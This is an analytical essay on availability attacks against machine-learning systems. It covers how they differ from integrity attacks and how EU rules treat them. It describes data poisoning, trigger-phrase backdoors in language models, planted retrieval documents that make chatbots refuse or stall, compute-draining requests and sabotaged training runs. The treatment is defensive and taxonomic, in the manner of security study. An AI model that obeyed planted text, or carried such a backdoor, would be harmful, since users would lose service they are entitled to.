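The idea that errors can make a system unavailable goes back at least to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early classification of attacks on machine learning. Its main example is a program that watches a network for intrusions. An integrity attack makes the program accept intrusions as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the program is "effectively unusable" and its owner may have to switch it off.

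Four of the five researchers later changed the definition. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes availability attacks as causing denial of service, usually through false alarms. Suppose a program that blocks intrusions screens 1,000 legitimate connections and 100 intrusions. One attack makes it block 900 of the legitimate connections, and another makes it miss 95 of the intrusions. The 2006 definition could cover both attacks, since a program that misses nearly every intrusion is useless too. The 2010 definition treats the blocked connections as a loss of availability and the missed intrusions as a loss of integrity.

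Both papers are about programs that act as gatekeepers. When a spam filter blocks a legitimate message, the recipient can't read it, even though the filter is running normally. The "No" entries for the spam filter in the table therefore apply to the filter and not to the mail. An image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog doesn't block anything, so the argument for treating general poisoning as an attack on availability is strong for filters and weaker for most other models. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless apply it to predictive AI in general.

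Shumailov and colleagues list data poisoning among attacks on confidentiality or integrity. They add that poisoning "can perhaps be seen as an availability attack" if it stops training or makes the model less accurate, but only in some contexts. Their example is an earlier attack on industrial control systems.

This caution affects their claim to have made the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. Nelson and colleagues had disabled SpamBayes 12 years earlier and called it an availability attack, so the claim holds if wrong answers don't count as unavailability. Barreno and colleagues had also suggested in their 2010 paper that an attacker could send many emails with pictures to a filter that analyses images, which would slow the filter and delay or even block other mail, but nobody had tested that idea.

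### How many errors are too many

The broad reading needs a threshold, because every model makes some mistakes. Neither paper by Barreno and colleagues gives a number. One possible threshold is the point where people would do better without the system. If a correct answer is worth *v* to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and the error rate is *e*, the system is worth using when

$$(1-e)\,v > e\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad e < \frac{v}{v+c}$$

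If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, people should stop using the system once its error rate reaches 25%. For a film recommender, where a bad suggestion does little harm, the threshold would be much higher.

This fits the spam filter well, since Nelson and colleagues judged it no longer worth using for most people once it misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. It is a poor fit for the poisoned image classifiers, because few people would abandon a classifier over a drop of 5.54 percentage points in accuracy. Most published "availability" poisoning of deep networks may therefore not have made anything unavailable.

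The amount of poison needed to make a system unusable also depends on how accurate it has to be. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 about an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner has to keep its error rate at or below ε, the attacker can in general prevent this when

$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Poisoning about 1% of the training data can be enough to make a system fail if it is allowed to be wrong only 1% of the time. A system allowed to be wrong 20% of the time can withstand up to about 17% poisoned data in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose the poisoned examples freely, so real attackers may need to poison more of the data.

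### The overlap with integrity

Critics of the broad reading can object that it merges availability with integrity. Every integrity attack makes some answers wrong, and under that reading it becomes an availability attack once enough answers are wrong. An online text from eCampusOntario calls the two equivalent when a classifier has only two classes. This has some mathematical basis, because swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" turns every false alarm into a missed attack. But the labels mean different things to users, since losing a job offer to the spam filter is a different problem from opening a virus.

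Vassilev and colleagues' definitions of integrity violations and availability poisoning also overlap. They describe an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly and produce the predictions an attacker wants. If the attacker wants a classifier to be wrong about everything, the attack fits both definitions.

Merging the two can also lead to the wrong remedy. The usual protection against lost availability is spare capacity, such as a second server in another city. But a second server doesn't help if it runs the same poisoned model. The operator needs to check the training data, which is the usual response to a loss of integrity.

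Availability attacks are arguably indiscriminate. An attacker who wants one forged payment approved needs the bank's fraud detector to work well on everything else, so that the bank keeps trusting it. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the bank to switch the detector off. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction for poisoning.

This reply does not easily account for two of the attacks described earlier. Souly and colleagues' backdoored models write gibberish only after a trigger phrase, and Shafran and colleagues' planted documents block the answer to a single question. Both attacks are highly selective, but the attacker wants to deny someone an answer, not to make anyone believe a false one.

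Selective attacks on availability aren't new either. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues includes attacks that make a system unusable for one person or one service, and the 2010 paper treats the breadth of an attack as independent of the kind of harm. It describes an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that learns rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph treats it as infected, then sends traffic resembling legitimate visits to one resource. Autograph learns to block that traffic, so real visitors lose access to the resource while the rest of the network works normally.

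Vassilev and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently. For generative AI, they count planted text that causes an empty reply or disables web search as an availability attack, even though it may affect only the few people whose questions retrieve it.

It makes more sense to separate an attack's scope, meaning how many people or requests it affects, from whether it harms availability or integrity, as the 2010 paper does. The type of harm depends on what the user receives. Gibberish, a refusal or no mail is a loss of availability because the user has nothing to use, while a plausible but false answer is a loss of integrity because the user may act on it.

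This test doesn't settle every case, because an attack can cause both kinds of harm. Ransomware, for example, alters files and also keeps their owner from using them. The vague answer about "Hotel California" is mostly useless, but the reader may also believe the accounts the attacker invented. Poisoning SpamBayes corrupted the filter's word scores and made it block people's mail, so both labels apply.

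### Who is authorised, and to how much

Availability protects authorised users' access, so a refusal isn't always a failure. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent isn't withholding anything users are entitled to. But if planted text makes it refuse a harmless question about a public figure, the user is denied an answer that the operator's rules allow. On the broad reading, that is a failure whether the cause is an attacker or an oversensitive filter. Where the operator's rules are vague, a fair test is whether a staff member who looked at the request would have allowed it.

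Authorisation also covers only a certain amount of use. If a free plan allows 20 messages a day, refusing the 21st is not a failure. But an operator short of processors could cut the limit to five, reject everything above that, and report perfect availability. To prevent this, availability has to be measured against what the operator promised before the shortage began. By that standard, DeepSeek's temporary limit on new registrations didn't deny service to existing users. People without accounts weren't yet authorised, so they don't count as having been denied service, though the effect on anyone trying to sign up was probably much the same.

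Bans work the same way, except when the ban is a mistake or an attacker provokes it. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that blocks the source of any intrusion. An attacker could send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, and the program would lock out an innocent user while working as designed.

Stolen keys raise the question of whether the authorised user is a person or an account. If a thief uses up the daily quota, the provider has processed every request the account was allowed, but the owner can't use the service they pay for. Availability should be judged by the owner's experience, because the provider never meant to authorise the thief.

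A large bill is only a loss of money until it affects access. In the earlier chatbot example, availability fails only when the monthly budget runs out on day 21. If the company finds more money by then, the chatbot stays available. The attack threatens availability from the start, but the three weeks before the budget runs out don't count as downtime.

Shortages and accidents are simpler to classify. They are failures of availability even when nobody intended them. When Anthropic assigned too few processors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026, customers who were entitled to answers got errors. That February, a faulty update left people unable to log in to ChatGPT.

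### Failures and attacks

A failure of availability occurs when users lose service, whatever the cause. An attack on availability is a deliberate attempt to cause such a failure, so a traffic flood counts even if the operator's filters absorb it. A bad update can cause a failure without any attack, and a thief who exhausts an owner's quota causes one through an attack aimed at something else.

Statistics need to separate attacks from outages, because a count of one is a poor measure of the other. Many recent chatbot outages came from faults or shortages rather than attacks, and operators stopped some attacks before they caused an outage.

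### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification. An ordinary chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

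Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, protection must include measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

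The article never mentions availability or denial of service, and it sets no minimum uptime or maximum response time. It clearly covers poisoning. A sponge example can slow a system without causing any mistake, so it is harder to classify, but the general duty to protect a system's "performance" probably covers it, since the list of specific attacks doesn't look exhaustive. A shortage of processors fits neither paragraph well, and an employee who sabotages a system may not count as a third party.

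Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires products with digital elements to protect the availability of essential and basic functions, including against denial-of-service attacks, according to ds.dk's *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, a document on the Danish standards body's website. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain of its conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Some developers of high-risk systems will therefore have to plan for denial of service, even though Article 15 doesn't mention it.

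None of these requirements applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, that article now applies from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main rules of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8*, which reproduces that law's final provisions.

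Systems already on the market before the AI Act's dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers also have little detailed guidance so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

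### Comparing the two stages

The table compares four kinds of attack. The first two columns cover attacks that enter during training, and the others cover attacks on a finished model.

| | Poisoned or slowed model | Sabotaged training run | Costly requests | Planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of entry | Training | Training | Inference | Inference |
| Stage of harm | Inference | Training | Inference | Inference |
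| Access needed | Some training data, the training process or the parameters | Developers' machines, or a place in federated training | Permission to send requests | Somewhere to put text that the system will read |
| Onset | When people use the model, perhaps months later | At once for a crash, later for corrupted results | Seconds or minutes | When the system next retrieves the text |
| Duration | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model | Until the saboteur loses access and engineers restore the run | Usually until the requests stop and the queue clears | Until somebody removes the text |
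| Who loses out | All users, or those whose prompts contain the trigger | Developers | Users of the same hardware, or whoever pays | Users whose questions bring up the text |
| Detection | Tests find general damage but usually miss triggers | Crashes are obvious, but their cause isn't | Long or expensive requests show up, but may be legitimate | The result may look like an ordinary refusal or delay |
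| Repair | Clean the data and retrain, or return to an earlier model | Restore the software and a sound checkpoint | Stop or limit the requests | Delete the text and anything copied from it |

Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who can change the source code but don't connect this with availability, so their catalogue has no obvious place for sabotage like that at ByteDance.

Attackers generally need the least access to send requests that use a lot of computation, since anyone with an account can try. But access to training can also be easy to get. Anybody could add to a SpamBayes filter's training data by sending an email, whereas an attacker may have to break into a private hospital system before sending it requests.

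The two stages also call for different kinds of detection. To find poisoning, Barreno and colleagues (2006) suggest testing a newly trained program on a set of known intrusions and similar examples, and looking for an unusual number of mistakes. To find an attacker probing a finished program, they suggest looking for a sudden cluster of inputs that are hard for the program to classify. Operators could apply this second idea to the searches behind sponge examples and ThinkTrap, which send many trial requests before the real attack. Barreno and colleagues present both ideas as speculative and warn that such detection can become an arms race.

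### What remains when an attack stops

An attack at inference usually ends when its requests finish, because the system then frees the processors and cache memory they occupied. The requests don't change the model's parameters, so later users get normal answers.

Recovery still takes time if a queue has built up. Suppose the system has *B* minutes of unfinished work when the attack ends, and ordinary requests keep it busy for a fraction ρ of the time. Only the remaining capacity can reduce the backlog, so the system needs

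$$t = \frac{B}{1-\rho}$$

minutes to clear it. If requests arrive at one and a half times the rate the system can handle for 20 minutes, 10 minutes of work is left over. With an ordinary load of 80%, clearing it takes 50 minutes, so the delay lasts much longer than the attack. The operator can recover faster by discarding old requests, some of which will be from people who have already given up.

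Training attacks last longer than inference attacks because training stores their effects in the model's parameters. The developer copies those parameters to every server that runs the model, and restarting a server reloads the same faulty parameters, so the harm continues even if the attacker does nothing more.

Someone who attacks a model by sending requests that take a lot of computation through a paid account has to keep paying for as long as the attack lasts, while someone who poisons a model only has to do so once, however many people use it afterwards. But the poisoning may not work, because filters may remove the poisoned data, later training may weaken its effect, or the developer may never release the model.

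Repair depends on when the poison entered. If it entered during fine-tuning and the developer kept the earlier model, switching back may take only minutes, but if it entered during pre-training, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. A company that runs its own model can replace it for everyone at once, but people who downloaded an open model must each replace their own copy, and some will never hear about the problem.

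### Exceptions to the pattern

Planted documents are the clearest exception. The attacker acts at inference and doesn't change the model, but a document that blocks an answer stays in the collection until somebody deletes it. The puzzle that an OverThink attack puts on a web page can likewise slow every chatbot that reads the page. The string that made Claude refuse also kept working as long as it stayed in a conversation. These attacks persist because something other than the model stores them.

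A thief can use stolen keys until the owner cancels them or they expire. An attack that uses up a daily spending cap keeps customers out until the next day, even if the attacker sends nothing more. Automatic retries can also prolong an outage, as they did at OpenAI in February 2026.

Sabotaged training runs are a different kind of exception, because the harm may never reach the public. At ByteDance, the direct victims were the people running the experiments. If engineers restore a sound checkpoint, the only effect on users is that they get the finished model later. If the engineers miss the tampering, they may release a damaged model, and users then have the same problem as with poisoned data.

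A backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, a requirement that Vassilev and colleagues say no other attack in the literature has. The hidden behaviour lasts as long as the model does, but service fails only while the trigger is in the prompt. An operator who knows the trigger can therefore filter it out and keep the service running while developers repair the model.

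Systems that keep learning are another exception. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous training can make a program easier to influence, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Continuous training can also limit how long the harm lasts. If an organisation retrains its spam filter every week on only the last 12 weeks of mail, a poisoned message drops out of the training set after 12 weeks, even if nobody notices it. If the organisation keeps all its old mail, poisoned messages stay in the training set until somebody finds them, although their share shrinks as new mail arrives.
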